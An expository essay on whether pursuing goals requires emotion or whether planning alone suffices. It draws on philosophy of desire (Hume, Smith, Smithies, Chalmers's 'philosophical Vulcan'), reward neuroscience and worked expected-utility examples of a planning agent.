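# Whether pursuing goals requires emotion, or whether planning alone is enough

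## The question and the terms it needs

People usually have feelings about the goals they pursue. They look forward to a holiday, dread an exam or crave a cigarette. Philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree about whether those feelings are necessary, or whether a system could pursue goals without emotion, expected pleasure or craving, by predicting outcomes, ranking them and acting to bring about the best one. The modern dispute owes much to the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose book *Descartes' Error* (1994) drew on cases of frontal brain damage to argue that intelligence requires emotion. In *Damasio's Error* (2009), the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman calls that argument invalid, and adds that whether its conclusion is true is a separate question.

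Someone with a sore molar books a dentist's appointment. She predicts that the tooth will get worse if she leaves it and that the drilling will hurt. She prefers a short pain this week to a longer one in the spring. She also feels something, probably dread of the drill. And something gets her to call on Monday morning instead of putting it off again. Prediction, preference, feeling and the start of the action are separate things, though they occur together so often that they are easy to confuse. Many people predict the worst, prefer to be treated and feel the dread but never call, and others call while thinking about something else.

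Choices alone don't show which of these ingredients produced them. *Combine or Separate Future Pain?* reports a randomized field experiment in which dental patients chose between having painful treatments in one session or in two. They tended to choose one. The service was free, and the length of surgery and the completion date were the same either way, so the preference seems to have been about the pain itself. It was also stable. Of 62 patients, five asked the dentist to change the plan during treatment, and 77% of the rest said a day later that they would choose the same again (82.5% after a week). Dread may have driven the choice, but a patient could also have calmly worked out that one painful session was better than two. The pain that patients already felt also affected their preference. This could be an effect of emotion, but present pain also gives patients information about what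 future pain will be like.

### The planning loop

A planner is a system that predicts the outcomes of possible actions, ranks them and acts on the best. Its work runs in a loop:

1. It represents the situation. The molar hurts, it is Monday, the clinic has openings.
2. It predicts what would follow from each action open to it, such as booking now, waiting a month or taking painkillers. The part that makes these predictions is the world model.
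3. It ranks the predicted outcomes. The number or ranking that measures how good an outcome is for the planner is its utility.
4. It chooses the action whose predicted outcome ranks highest.
5. It acts.
6. It checks what happened against what it predicted, updates its picture of the situation and goes round again. If the receptionist has nothing for six weeks, another clinic may now rank first.

No planner can follow every consequence to the end of time. Many look a few steps ahead and then fall back on a value function, which is a learned estimate of how good a situation is, given everything likely to follow from it. (The arithmetic comes with a worked example later.)

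None of the six steps refers to a feeling, so anyone who thinks that pursuing goals requires feeling has to explain which step fails without it. It may be the ranking, since it's fair to ask where a system's utilities come from if nothing matters to it. It may be the step from choosing to acting, since people often decide to do something, such as go to the dentist, and then put it off. Or the loop may run well without feeling once started, but need feeling to start.

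### What counts as affect

Affect is the umbrella term for emotions, moods, pleasures, pains and urges. Valence is how good or bad such a state is, either in how it feels or in how it functions. Usage varies widely. *Wearable-Based Affect Recognition*, a review of devices meant to detect people's states from bodily signals, follows the psychologist James Russell in using "affect" more narrowly. There it means a short-lived bodily and neural state that a person can notice as a raw feeling and that isn't about anything in particular. An emotion, in this scheme, has an object, such as the drill that a person fears.

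"Emotion" is harder still to define. *The Influences of Emotion on Learning and Memory* cites a survey of 92 definitions and nine sceptical statements, and takes from it a broad definition in which emotions can produce feelings of pleasure or displeasure, shape how a person appraises things, change the body, and motivate behaviour. That may do for everyday purposes, but if motivating behaviour is part of what makes something an emotion, it will be no great discovery that motivated behaviour involves emotion.

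Sloman makes a similar complaint. He reads Damasio and many others as assuming that all choices, especially those between conflicting motives, depend on emotions. He thinks experience shows that people learn to settle such conflicts calmly, even coldly, from preferences they have or principles they accept. If all those preferences and principles are called emotions, the claim that choice requires emotion means only that choice requires preferences, which nobody denied, and a chess program counts as emotional because it prefers winning.

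Sloman's evidence is weak. He says he won't argue the point, and he relies on introspection about calm choices, which might miss a faint feeling. The complaint about definitions still holds, because it requires only that they leave open whether cold choice occurs.

Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, describe emotions as processes that arise when motives, beliefs and perceptions interact, as when violating one motive disturbs the pursuit of others. On this view, a robot with enough motives might well have emotions, but it wouldn't need them to have motives.

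The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls ties goals and emotion together much more tightly. As *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents his theory, a single specification of a reward, written in the genes or learned, explains both why an animal works to get the reward and why it feels emotion when the reward arrives or fails to arrive. He points out that this is efficient, because evolution has to specify the goal only once. This is a plausible account of how animals came to be built, but it leaves open whether a differently built system could have the goal without the emotion. Even in animals, the two can separate. *Toward a common theory for learning from reward, affect, and motivation* treats reward, affect and motivation as related but separable, and gives the example of an overfull diner, for whom the food is still a reward but the motivation to eat it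 has weakened.

### Felt states and states that do the same job

A claim about affect can concern how a state feels or only what it does. Fear, for instance, is felt, but it also draws attention to a threat, interrupts other activity and prepares the body to flee. A functional emotion is an internal state that influences behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not anyone feels it.

Sloman (2001), in *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, describes several disputes about whether emotion and conscious experience can occur separately, even in humans. Some people think an emotion must, by definition, be experienced, while others find it obvious that a man can be angry or infatuated without knowing it, even when his friends can tell. Some regard pains and pleasures as emotions, while others point out that a pin-prick can hurt without upsetting anybody. A footballer absorbed in a game apparently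 enjoys it while attending only to the ball and the other players, and it is an open question whether his enjoyment includes a further inner experience that he doesn't notice. Sloman says it isn't clear whether people who argue about this disagree about the facts or about what the word means.

Laboratory work suggests that an unfelt process may do part of the job of affect. The psychologists Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, cite a study in which experimenters flashed happy or angry faces too briefly for people to see. The faces changed how much people then wanted a drink, even though they noticed no emotional reaction in themselves. But this happened in brains that have feelings, so it doesn't show that a system without feelings could do the same job.

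The word "dread" has the same ambiguity. *Social discounting of pain* points out that some researchers use it for a subjective or bodily state of waiting for pain, some for the apparent disadvantage of waiting when people choose when to be hurt, and some for both. The paper applies the label to the choice of sooner pain without committing to the other meanings. This is sensible, but it means that a finding of "dread" in this sense does not by itself show what people felt.

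Whether a state in a machine is a functional emotion depends on what it does within the whole system. Naming a variable "angry" doesn't make it one, even if the variable switches on under certain conditions and triggers certain behaviour. Sloman has written simulated robots of this sort, which can be glum, surprised, neutral or happy, and he calls them only an elementary teaching tool.

### Forecasts of feeling and feelings about the future

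An anticipated emotion is a prediction of how one will feel later, while an anticipatory emotion is a feeling someone has now about something that may happen. A dental patient who thinks "I'll be relieved on Friday" is predicting an emotion, and she can do so without feeling any emotion at the time. If her stomach turns with dread as she makes the prediction, the dread is an anticipatory emotion.

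Researchers separate anticipatory from anticipated emotion by how they word their questions. *How do emotions respond to outcome values and influence choice?* describes experiments by Schlösser and colleagues, who offered students a choice between $5 for certain and a coin flip for $10. They measured anticipatory emotion by asking how the students felt "right now" about choosing an option, and anticipated emotion by asking how they would feel if the option led to a given result. Anticipatory emotion predicted choices independently of anticipated emotion and of how likely the students thought each outcome was.

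*An Investigation on Integral Emotions as Parallel Predictors for Risky Financial Behavior* reviews a dispute over whether the forecast can set off the feeling. The "risk-as-feelings" account of Loewenstein and colleagues allows that it can, while Schlösser and colleagues hold that the two are distinct and may not trigger each other.

Dread also gives ordinary theories of choice some trouble. Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2013), in *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, note that standard theories predict that people will put off a punishment, whereas people often seem to want pain over with. An earlier study by Loewenstein had participants who would pay more to avoid an electric shock a year away than one three days away. The economist Chris Dawson and the psychologist Samuel Johnson build this into a formula. Dawson and Johnson (2026), in *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic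 Preferences*, write a person's total expected utility as

U = U_C + U_A

where U_C is the expected pleasure or displeasure of the outcome itself and U_A is the dread or savouring that builds up over the wait. A longer wait before a shock makes U_A more negative, so a sooner shock can come out ahead.

In this model, the dread comes after the decision, during the wait, and influences the decision only because the person forecasts it. A planner could treat U_A like any other quantity. It would have to predict that somebody will feel dread, but would not have to feel any while deciding. The dread need not be the planner's own, as when a parent booking something for a child predicts the child's dread. Feelings at the moment of choice, of the kind Schlösser and colleagues measured, are harder to account for in this way because they may influence the choice directly rather than as predicted outcomes.

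### "Liking", "wanting" and two ways of choosing

Neuroscientists who study reward put "liking" and "wanting" in quotation marks because they use the words in technical senses. "Liking" is the brain's pleasure reaction to a reward. Experimenters measure it in animals by facial reactions. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and Robinson and Berridge describe the same reactions in apes, monkeys and rats. "Wanting", or incentive salience, is the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, exerts on behaviour. Neither is the same as wanting in the everyday sense. The woman with the bad tooth wants to see the dentist, but the sign outside the surgery probably exerts little pull on her.

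Dopamine is a chemical messenger between nerve cells, and researchers have long argued about its role in reward. *The Role of Estrogen Signaling and Exercise in Drug Abuse* lists three rival proposals: that dopamine produces the pleasure of a reward, that it carries learned predictions about reward, or that it makes rewards and their cues motivating. Robinson and Berridge defend the third, chiefly because rats with blocked or depleted dopamine kept their normal facial reactions to sweetness. They report that the field now largely agrees with them that dopamine does not produce pleasure. They have a stake in that judgment, though they acknowledge that prominent addiction researchers still write as if it did.

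A model-based system chooses an action by using a world model to predict the results, while a model-free system relies on stored values learned from past reward, without working out what the action will lead to this time. If the clinic moves across town, a model-based patient who hears about the move goes to the new address. A purely model-free patient keeps going to the old building until enough wasted trips have lowered the stored value of going there. Goal-directed action, in the technical sense, depends both on knowing what the action leads to and on what that outcome is worth now, so model-free choice doesn't count as goal-directed, even when it is useful.

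Nothing in the definitions makes planning unemotional or habit emotional. The stored value that a habit relies on is only a number, and a person can plan while terrified.

### Three senses of "needed"

"Pursuing goals requires affect" can mean at least three things, and different evidence would refute each.

The claim that pursuing goals requires affect, if meant in principle, applies to anything that could pursue a goal, whether person, rat or machine. A single system that pursues goals without affect would refute it. In practice, people dispute whether a proposed counterexample really pursues goals and whether it really lacks affect, and loose definitions can settle either question too easily. Counting the system's utility as a kind of affect makes the claim impossible to refute, while counting a thermostat as pursuing goals makes it too easy to refute. It also matters whether the claim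 is about felt affect or about function, since a machine that feels nothing might still have states that serve the same function as affect.

The more modest claim is that human brains use affect to pursue goals, even if other ways of pursuing them are possible. A person who pursued goals without the relevant kind of affect would refute it. The kind must be specified because someone who has lost fear may still feel pleasure.

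The claim about performance is that affect makes planning faster, more reliable or less demanding of computation and experience. A system without affect would refute it by getting equal results with the same amount of time, computation and learning experience. The answer could easily differ between tasks. In *Do Intelligent Robots Need Emotion?*, the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa (2017) argues that robot designers should merge emotion with every part of the architecture. This design principle is best read as a claim about performance, and it could be right even if a robot without emotion could still pursue goals, only badly.

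If the claim in principle is true, the claim about humans follows. People often make the reverse inference, which fails. Sloman describes AI researchers who took Damasio's patients as proof that intelligence needs emotion and began building models with an "emotion" module, but even a sound argument from those patients would apply only to human brains.

Sloman thinks the argument is flawed. Damage to the frontal lobes impairs both emotion and sensible conduct, but that doesn't show that conduct depends on emotion. A dead battery silences a car's horn and stops the car from starting, even though the horn doesn't start the engine. A car that starts with a broken horn shows that starting doesn't depend on the horn. Similarly, a patient who loses an emotional capacity but still pursues goals is evidence against the view that pursuing goals depends on that capacity. A patient who loses both may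 have lost something both depend on.

So brain-injured patients bear mainly on the claim about humans. A patient could also refute the claim in principle, but only by still pursuing goals after losing all affect, and Damasio's two famous cases had lost only certain kinds of emotional reaction. Animal experiments can separate pleasure, pull and knowledge of outcomes more cleanly than brain injuries do, but they require an inference from rats to people. Philosophical argument, formal models and artificial agents bear on the claim in principle. Artificial agents are also the best test of performance, because an engineer can run the same agent with and without the emotion-like state and compare the results. Laboratory studies of ordinary people show whether feelings influence choices, but not whether choosing depends on them. Addiction also bears on the human claim, since the pull on a person's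 behaviour can grow even when their pleasure does not and they plan to act otherwise.

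## Whether wanting something requires feeling something

Philosophers have mostly addressed whether pursuing goals requires emotion in principle by arguing about desire. If pursuing a goal means wanting something, and wanting something means feeling something, then nothing could pursue a goal without feeling. Both premises can be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. She will typically make herself a cup, feel an urge for one if she has to wait, and think differently. Theories of desire differ over which of these effects Nora could lose and still want the tea.

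### Hume's argument

The classic argument that reason alone moves nobody comes from David Hume, in *Of the will and direct passions*, a part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). It goes roughly like this:

1. People reason in two ways. They work out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or they discover causes and effects.
2. Arithmetic alone moves nobody. A merchant adds up his accounts to learn what sum will pay his debt.
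3. Knowing that one thing causes another moves nobody who is indifferent to both.
4. What ends the indifference is a passion, an attraction or aversion that comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain.
5. So reason can direct an action but can't start one.

Hume concluded that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He added that a passion, unlike a belief, doesn't represent anything, so it can't be false. At worst, it rests on a false belief. In his view, someone who would rather see the world destroyed than have a scratched finger has made no error of reasoning.

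The first three premises don't rule out pursuing goals by planning alone. A world model's prediction of a worse toothache by spring leads to a dentist visit only when combined with a ranking on which toothache is bad. Only premise 4 brings in affect, and Hume's "passion" covers more than the word suggests. He allowed for calm passions, such as kindness to children, which are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling or sensation". He thought people mistake them for reason because reasoning feels much the same. He also denied that the strongest passions are the most agitated, since a passion that has become a settled principle of action usually stops causing agitation. And he didn't think every passion aims at pleasure. When someone injured him, he wanted that person punished, apart from any pleasure or advantage to himself.

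The calm passions make Hume's view more believable but harder to test. When someone acts coolly and reports no feeling, a follower of Hume infers a calm passion from the action, while an opponent says that reason alone produced it. Both accounts fit what the person did and felt. Hume said that calm passions produce "little emotion", not that they produce none. But if a passion needn't be felt at all, the word just means whatever makes an outcome matter to someone's choice, and a planner's utility could count as a passion.

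### Desire as a direction of fit

Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, defended a version of Hume's view that leaves feeling out. It relies on a contrast between two directions of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world. A woman who believes her tooth is sound, and then sees a crack in it, should give up the belief. If she *wants* her tooth to be sound and sees a crack, she has no reason to give up the desire. It's the tooth that has to change. Smith's argument is short:

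1. Having a motivating reason involves having a goal.
2. Having a goal is being in a state that the world is to be made to fit.
3. Being in a state that the world is to be made to fit is desiring.
4. So having a motivating reason involves desiring.

No premise mentions a feeling. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Smith takes a desire to be a set of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs. Someone can have such dispositions while asleep. This fits how people ordinarily talk about wanting: a person may have wanted to keep her teeth for forty years but felt the wish perhaps a dozen times.

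The conclusion may be trivial. Hopes and wishes also have this direction of fit, and Smith deals with them by widening "desire" to "pro-attitude", a term for any favourable attitude. The MIT notes point out that if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then every action has a desire behind it by definition. Sloman had the same complaint about calling every preference an emotion. An opponent who thinks that beliefs about what's worthwhile can move people to act could accept premises 1 and 2 and say that such beliefs are also states the world is to be made to fit. Neil Sinhababu defends a Humean theory with more content, in which action requires a desire and reasoning can change a person's desires only if it starts from a desire she already has.

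Under Smith's theory, a planner needs very little to want something. A system that ranks a sound tooth above a cracked one, and acts to bring about the sound one, has a state with the right direction of fit. It needs a utility, but Smith's argument does not require that having one feel like anything.

### Pleasure as the source of motives

Psychological hedonists hold that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and the avoidance of their own pain. A popular argument for this view is that people enjoy getting what they want, so the enjoyment must be what they were after all along. The English clergyman Joseph Butler attacked that inference in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He argued that food pleases a hungry man because he wants food, and that if he wanted nothing except pleasure, he would have nothing to enjoy getting.

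Butler's objection defeats the inference, but hedonism can survive it. Some pleasures, such as a sweet taste, don't seem to depend on any earlier desire. A hedonist can also argue that the desire for food comes from a desire for pleasure. The man wants pleasure and has learned that food provides it, so he wants food. The desire for food still comes before the pleasure of eating, as Butler said, but the desire for pleasure comes before both.

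In *The Reward Event and Motivation* (1990), the philosopher Carolyn Morillo used brain science to make a new case for hedonism. She proposed that one kind of brain event, which she identified with pleasure, motivates people in its own right, and that everything else motivates them through its connection with that event. She presented this as a hypothesis about how people happen to work, and acknowledged that too little was known to be confident in it. If she was right, her account supports the claim that human brains depend on affect, but not the claim that wanting requires feeling in principle. Her identification of reward with pleasure also looks less secure now, because rats with depleted dopamine still show pleasure reactions to sweetness.

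Unlike Morillo, Timothy Schroeder distinguished the motivation, pleasure and reward that usually go with desire. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), he argued that only reward is essential. He used "reward" as a term from learning theory. An outcome is a reward for a creature if representing it helps produce a learning signal that makes the creature more disposed to do whatever led to that outcome. On this view, to want something for its own sake is to have it set up as a reward. Wanting normally causes motivation and pleasure, but either can be missing. For example, a football fan can want her team to have won last night without being motivated to act, since nothing she does now will help.

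Schroeder's theory has the odd implication that a planner with a fixed utility function that never learns from reward would want nothing, even if it chose the best-ranked action every time. A very simple learner, however, might want things without feeling anything. His theory therefore doesn't support the idea that wanting requires pleasure, but it doesn't count planning as wanting either.

Declan Smithies's *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* is the most developed recent attempt to build feeling into desire. Smithies thinks that wanting something consists in feeling pleasure at the imagined prospect of having it, or displeasure at the imagined prospect of not having it, or in being disposed to feel these. On his view, people can still want things other than pleasure.

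Smithies brings imagination into his account through an invented case. The philosopher Galen Strawson had considered a simpler view, on which a desire is a disposition to feel pleased when you believe you've got what you want. Smithies imagines Charlotte, who wants to watch bossaball, an obscure sport, but loses interest as soon as she believes that she will get the chance or that she won't. So she wants to watch it but isn't disposed to be pleased about getting to. She does enjoy imagining it, though, and for Smithies this is enough for the desire. Enjoying imagining something is different from being pleased that it is true. Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* enjoys imagining that Demetrius loves her, and it hurts her that he doesn't.

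In another of Smithies's cases, Barbara is watching the game while depressed. She asks the bartender not to change the channel, and when he agrees she feels nothing. Smithies says that her depression blocks her disposition to feel pleasure without removing it, as packing can stop a fragile glass from breaking without making it less fragile. So even on his theory, someone can want a thing and act to get it while feeling nothing, as long as she has the disposition to feel. This makes the theory hard to refute by pointing to a patient who acts but feels nothing, since a blocked disposition and a missing one may look the same from outside. Smithies acknowledges that the difference is hard to spell out, but he regards this as a general problem about dispositions.

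Smithies also says that motivation is neither necessary nor sufficient for desire, so a creature could be motivated while desiring nothing. A being with no capacity for pleasure would have no desires, but his definition still allows it to pursue goals. In the argument that opened this section, his theory supports the claim that wanting requires feeling but conflicts with the claim that pursuing goals requires wanting.

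### Motives that begin in reasons

Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), agreed with Humeans that anyone who acts for a reason wants to do what she does. He denied that the wanting always has to come first. Hunger just arises. The desire to go shopping after finding the fridge empty is different, because the person arrives at it by thinking. A Humean has no trouble with this example, since the thinking started from hunger. But Nagel held that some desires rest on nothing except the recognition of a reason:

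1. A consideration such as "this tooth will hurt in the spring" can move someone to act now.
2. When it does, it's true that she wants to act, but this simply follows from the fact that the consideration moved her.
3. So the fact that everyone who acts has a desire doesn't show that a desire was among the things that moved them.

Nagel's best case is prudence. Suppose the woman's tooth doesn't hurt yet but will in the spring. She will then have a reason to want relief, and Nagel thought this gives her a reason to book an appointment today, whatever she wants or feels now. A Humean can reply that her reason comes from a present desire for her own future comfort. But then someone who lacked that desire would have no reason to avoid agony next month, which is hard to believe.

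It does seem to me a mistake to treat that as settling the matter against Hume, who was asking what moves people.

A Humean can accept that a person has a reason to make a booking and still insist that she won't call unless something makes her care.

Smith discusses this gap in his part of Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). He asks how deliberation could lead to action if people could judge an option desirable and then coherently think "so what?". Adding a separate desire to do whatever is desirable doesn't help, because something would still have to connect that desire to the deliberation. He concludes that judging an option desirable normally produces a desire for it without the help of a further desire. But he also quotes the philosopher Michael Stocker on depression and apathy, in which a person "sees all the good to be won or saved" and lacks the will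 or strength to pursue it. Smith calls this a form of irrationality. Such cases show that a judgment of value isn't always enough to move a human being, but what is missing could be either a feeling or an unfelt process that turns rankings into actions.

### The philosophical Vulcan

David Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, describes a being that puts these theories to the test. A philosophical Vulcan is conscious. It perceives, thinks and acts, but it never experiences pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. It won't eat good food for the enjoyment or shout in anger. It may still have the goal of advancing science or helping those around it, because it judges these things to be important. (Mr Spock of *Star Trek* doesn't qualify, since he is half human and has some human emotions.)

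| View of motivation | Does the Vulcan want anything? | Can it pursue goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Passions, which must be felt | No | No |
| Passions, which may be unfelt | Yes | Yes |
| States that the world is to be made to fit | Yes | Yes |
| Psychological hedonism | No | No |
| Reward as a learning signal | Yes, if it learns in the right way | Yes |
| Pleasure in what one imagines | No | Nothing in the definition prevents it |
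| Motives that begin in reasons | Yes, once a reason moves it | Yes |

Only two of these views rule out a Vulcan with goals, and both do so by making felt affect part of motivation. Their defenders can still argue that the Vulcan is impossible, for example because every conscious state includes some affect. Chalmers answers that many ordinary perceptions and thoughts seem neutral, and that standard scientific models of affect include a neutral point between positive and negative. This makes a neutral moment plausible, but it gives less support to the idea that a being could spend its whole life in neutral states and still get things done.

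One could also deny that anything could move a being without affect. Chalmers quotes a lecture in which Kant says that rational beings without pleasure and displeasure would know all objects "without being moved by them". Chalmers replies that people do many mundane things with no associated affect, and that neuroscientists find "wanting" without "liking" and "liking" without "wanting". If motivation can occur without affect, he finds it hard to see why it couldn't occur in a being with no capacity for affect.

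Everyday cases are weaker evidence than they look that people can want things without feeling anything. A man who takes out the bins without feeling anything may be doing it to avoid the smell, and a lifetime of feelings has shaped his habits. The neuroscience is limited for other reasons. "Wanting" in its technical sense is an urge, which is quite different from judging that science is important and working towards it, and urges count as affect in the broad sense. Chalmers defines affect more narrowly, as experience that is positive or negative. Under his definition, a Vulcan could feel an urge as long as it was neither pleasant nor unpleasant, so a reader who thinks that goals require urges could accept that this Vulcan has goals.

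Human cases only partly resemble a Vulcan, who has no positive or negative feelings. Chalmers mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who doesn't feel physical pain and has little or no experience of fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of positive experiences. People with anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure that often comes with depression, are closer to lacking positive feelings, but some researchers think reduced motivation is the more important part of that condition.

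A hypothetical Vulcan astronomer stays up late for a clear sky. She judges the observation worth having, ranks staying up above sleeping, and reschedules when clouds come in. This sequence makes sense without the eagerness and disappointment that readers will probably imagine in her, so the case seems coherent as far as felt affect goes. But she still has states that function as success and setback, and she still treats some outcomes as better than others. Nicolas Delon's *Agential value* argues that valence doesn't require sentience, and if that is right, she has valence without feeling it. The case therefore counts against the claim that pursuing goals requires felt affect, but not against the claim that it requires something that plays the same role as affect.

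Smithies raises a further objection using Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who has a brute disposition to turn on radios but doesn't want to hear the news or enjoy the music. Smithies says that Radioman has no good reason to turn on radios, and that a being without affect likewise has no good reason to act. Chalmers replies that Vulcans, unlike Radioman, act because they judge their ends to be important. Smithies asks what justifies those judgments. If nothing does, they can't justify an action, and if something does, the judgment only passes on that justification. Chalmers answers that beliefs about mathematics face the same regress, yet nobody concludes that they need support from feelings.

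Chalmers has the stronger argument about the ability to pursue goals, because Radioman turns on the radios whether or not he is justified in doing so. The objection bears on the question of moral status, which is whether an unfeeling agent's goals have any value to itself or to anyone else.

### Whether an unfeeling agent matters for its own sake

A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake in moral decisions. Many philosophers, following Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer, tie moral status to the capacity for suffering and enjoyment. Chalmers calls their view affective sentientism and thinks it is nearly obviously false. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive, and wrong to kill five Vulcans to save one ordinary human.

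He supports these intuitions with an argument about people whose pleasures and pains are very faint. If they matter about as much as anyone else, it would be strange if the tiny step from faint pleasures and pains to none made an enormous moral difference. If they matter much less, then actual people with a narrow emotional range matter less than other people, which he also calls monstrous. The argument has some force, but a similar one raises a problem for his own view. He is inclined to think that moral status requires consciousness, and the step from the faintest consciousness to none is presumably tiny too.

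Smithies suspects that the intuition about killing Vulcans confuses being worth protecting with mattering for one's own sake. A forest can be worth protecting only because of what it does for other beings, and perhaps a Vulcan is like that. Chalmers replies that killing a Vulcan would be about as bad even if its death affected nobody else. At this point they seem to be relying on opposing intuitions.

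Luke Roelofs, in *Sentientism, Motivation, and Philosophical Vulcans*, takes a middle position. He holds that motivating consciousness is what matters, meaning any conscious state that presents its subject with reasons for action. Pleasure and pain qualify, and so might a Vulcan's conscious judgment that its work is important. Chalmers finds this view much more tenable than affective sentientism but still too narrow. He imagines a pure thinker who contemplates mathematics without sensations, feelings or any motivation to act, and he thinks killing it would be seriously wrong.

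If a Vulcan's goals and projects give it moral status, consciousness may not be necessary for moral status. Chalmers allows, for the sake of argument, that a philosophical zombie, which behaves like a person but has no consciousness, could have desires that don't involve affect. He says his intuition about Vulcans doesn't carry over to zombies, though he remains unsure about them. But other philosophers, including Shelly Kagan and Peter Carruthers, are listed in the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* as denying that moral standing requires sentience and basing it instead on certain kinds of desire or agency. Joshua Shepherd's *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies* uses Vulcans and zombies to compare the views that valenced experience is necessary, that any consciousness is enough, and that consciousness isn't necessary.

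The disagreement would matter most for a real being that was conscious but felt neither pleasure nor pain. Chalmers doubts that any animal is like this, because affect seems to be among the most primitive kinds of consciousness. Artificial systems are more likely candidates. Engineers know how to build analogues of perception and thought, but they have no agreed way of building affect, though some people have proposed equating it with reward in a learning system. Wasserziehr (2025), in *The moral ambiguity of the AI consciousness debate*, similarly complains that recent speculation about artificial consciousness has concentrated on cognitive architecture, while standard accounts of moral status presuppose consciousness with valence. An affective sentientist might therefore recommend building AI systems without affect, so that nobody can harm them. Chalmers warns that if those systems were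 conscious anyway, treating them as tools could be a moral catastrophe.

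## What a planning algorithm needs, with a worked example

A planner often has to choose between a modest gain that is likely and a larger one that isn't. Expected utility theory is the standard way to compare them. For each action, the planner multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(action) = P(outcome 1) × U(outcome 1) + P(outcome 2) × U(outcome 2) + …

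LibreTexts' *Probability and Decision Making*, part of a logic textbook, describes the result as a weighted average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reduces the theory to one rule: choose the act with the highest expected utility. People often break this rule, and philosophers dispute whether people should always follow it, but a programmer can build it into a planning algorithm.

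Suppose a planner's goal is to get a bicycle lamp, which adds 10 points to its score. Shop A has the lamp with probability 0.9, and the trip subtracts 3 points. Shop B has it with probability 0.5, and the trip subtracts 1 point. The planner loses the points for the trip whether or not it gets the lamp.

- Shop A scores 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6.
- Shop B scores 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.
- Staying home scores 0.

The planner goes to A. Now suppose the old lamp turns out to work after all, if someone hits it, so that a new one is worth only 4. The shops, the odds and the costs are the same as before, but B now wins:

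| Worth of the lamp | Do costs count? | Shop A | Shop B | Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | Yes | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The choice switches from A to B when the lamp's worth falls below 5, and from B to staying home when it falls below 2. In the last row, the planner gives no weight to the lamp or the cost of a trip, so all three options tie. Its world model still correctly predicts that A has the lamp nine times out of ten, but that prediction gives no reason to choose one option over another.

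Prediction alone doesn't select an action, so a planner also needs a ranking of outcomes. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) illustrates this with Lewis Carroll's Cheshire Cat, who tells Alice that if she doesn't much care where she gets to, it doesn't matter which way she goes. The paper defines a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions of experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations.

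They also doubt that a world model can come first, with the ranking added later. Someone crossing a busy road needs to represent the crossing and the pedestrian signal. Someone hailing a taxi on the same road needs to represent which vehicles are taxis and whether they are free. The planner with the lamp has no use for the colour of the shop doors. If Amir and colleagues are right, the ranking matters even earlier than the shop example suggests, because it helps determine what is worth predicting. (Some theories go further and treat the goal itself as a kind of prediction.)

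The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility theory (2022) lists risk aversion, imprecise probabilities, goods that can't be compared and infinite values as challenges to the theory. These challenges concern how to rank options and whether a complete ranking exists. They don't suggest that a planner could choose for a reason without having any preferences.

### Whether a ranking is already affect

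Planning alone is arguably enough. The planner's utilities steer it towards some outcomes rather than others, and what Hume called a calm passion, if unfelt, would do no more than that.

The case against counting these scores as emotions seems stronger. Adding 100 to every score in the first row of the table gives A, B and home 106, 104 and 100, and subtracting 10 from the original scores gives −4, −6 and −10, but the planner goes to A every time. Its choices rank the outcomes without settling whether any of them is good. A ranking lacks the neutral point that lies between pleasure and displeasure. It also has no intensity, since doubling all the scores leaves the choices the same. And a utility can have no effect until the planner looks it up, whereas fear grabs attention and readies the body on its own.

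The planner would act the same wherever a programmer put the zero. Someone who thinks that a ranking is affect can reply that staying home is a natural zero, but that is only a natural choice for the programmer.

In *A proposal for a study of motive processing*, the AI researchers Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) use the more neutral word "motivator" for any mechanism or representation that tends to produce, change or select actions in the light of beliefs. The planner's utilities fit this definition, which leaves open whether they are affect. Calling them affect would make the claim that pursuing goals requires affect trivially true. A more substantial claim would have to give affect a role beyond that of utilities.

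### The cost of looking ahead

The planner considered only one trip. Suppose it can make a second if the first fails, each trip lowers the score by the same amount as before, and the two shops' stocks are independent. If it starts with B, it loses 1 for the trip, gets the lamp half the time, and otherwise goes to A, which is worth 6. The expected score is −1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 7. If it starts with A and goes to B only if A fails, the expected score is −3 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.4. Looking two steps ahead instead of one therefore changes the planner's first choice from A to B.

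Looking further ahead soon takes a lot of computation. With ten options at each step, there are 10⁶ = 1,000,000 possible six-step paths. This assumes that each action has one predictable outcome. If each action could turn out in two ways, there would be 20⁶ = 64 million paths.

A planner that stops after two steps has only a hundred paths to examine, but it needs a value function to score each stopping place. In the lamp example, the value function would assign 6 to standing outside shop B without a lamp, so the planner wouldn't have to work out the trip to A again. But if the stored value were 0 instead of 6, starting with B would score only 4, and the planner would wrongly start with A.

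A value function lets a planner find plans sooner, but an exhaustive search would eventually find the same ones. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has remarked that a value function adds only speed. People also seem to save effort by dropping plans that begin badly.

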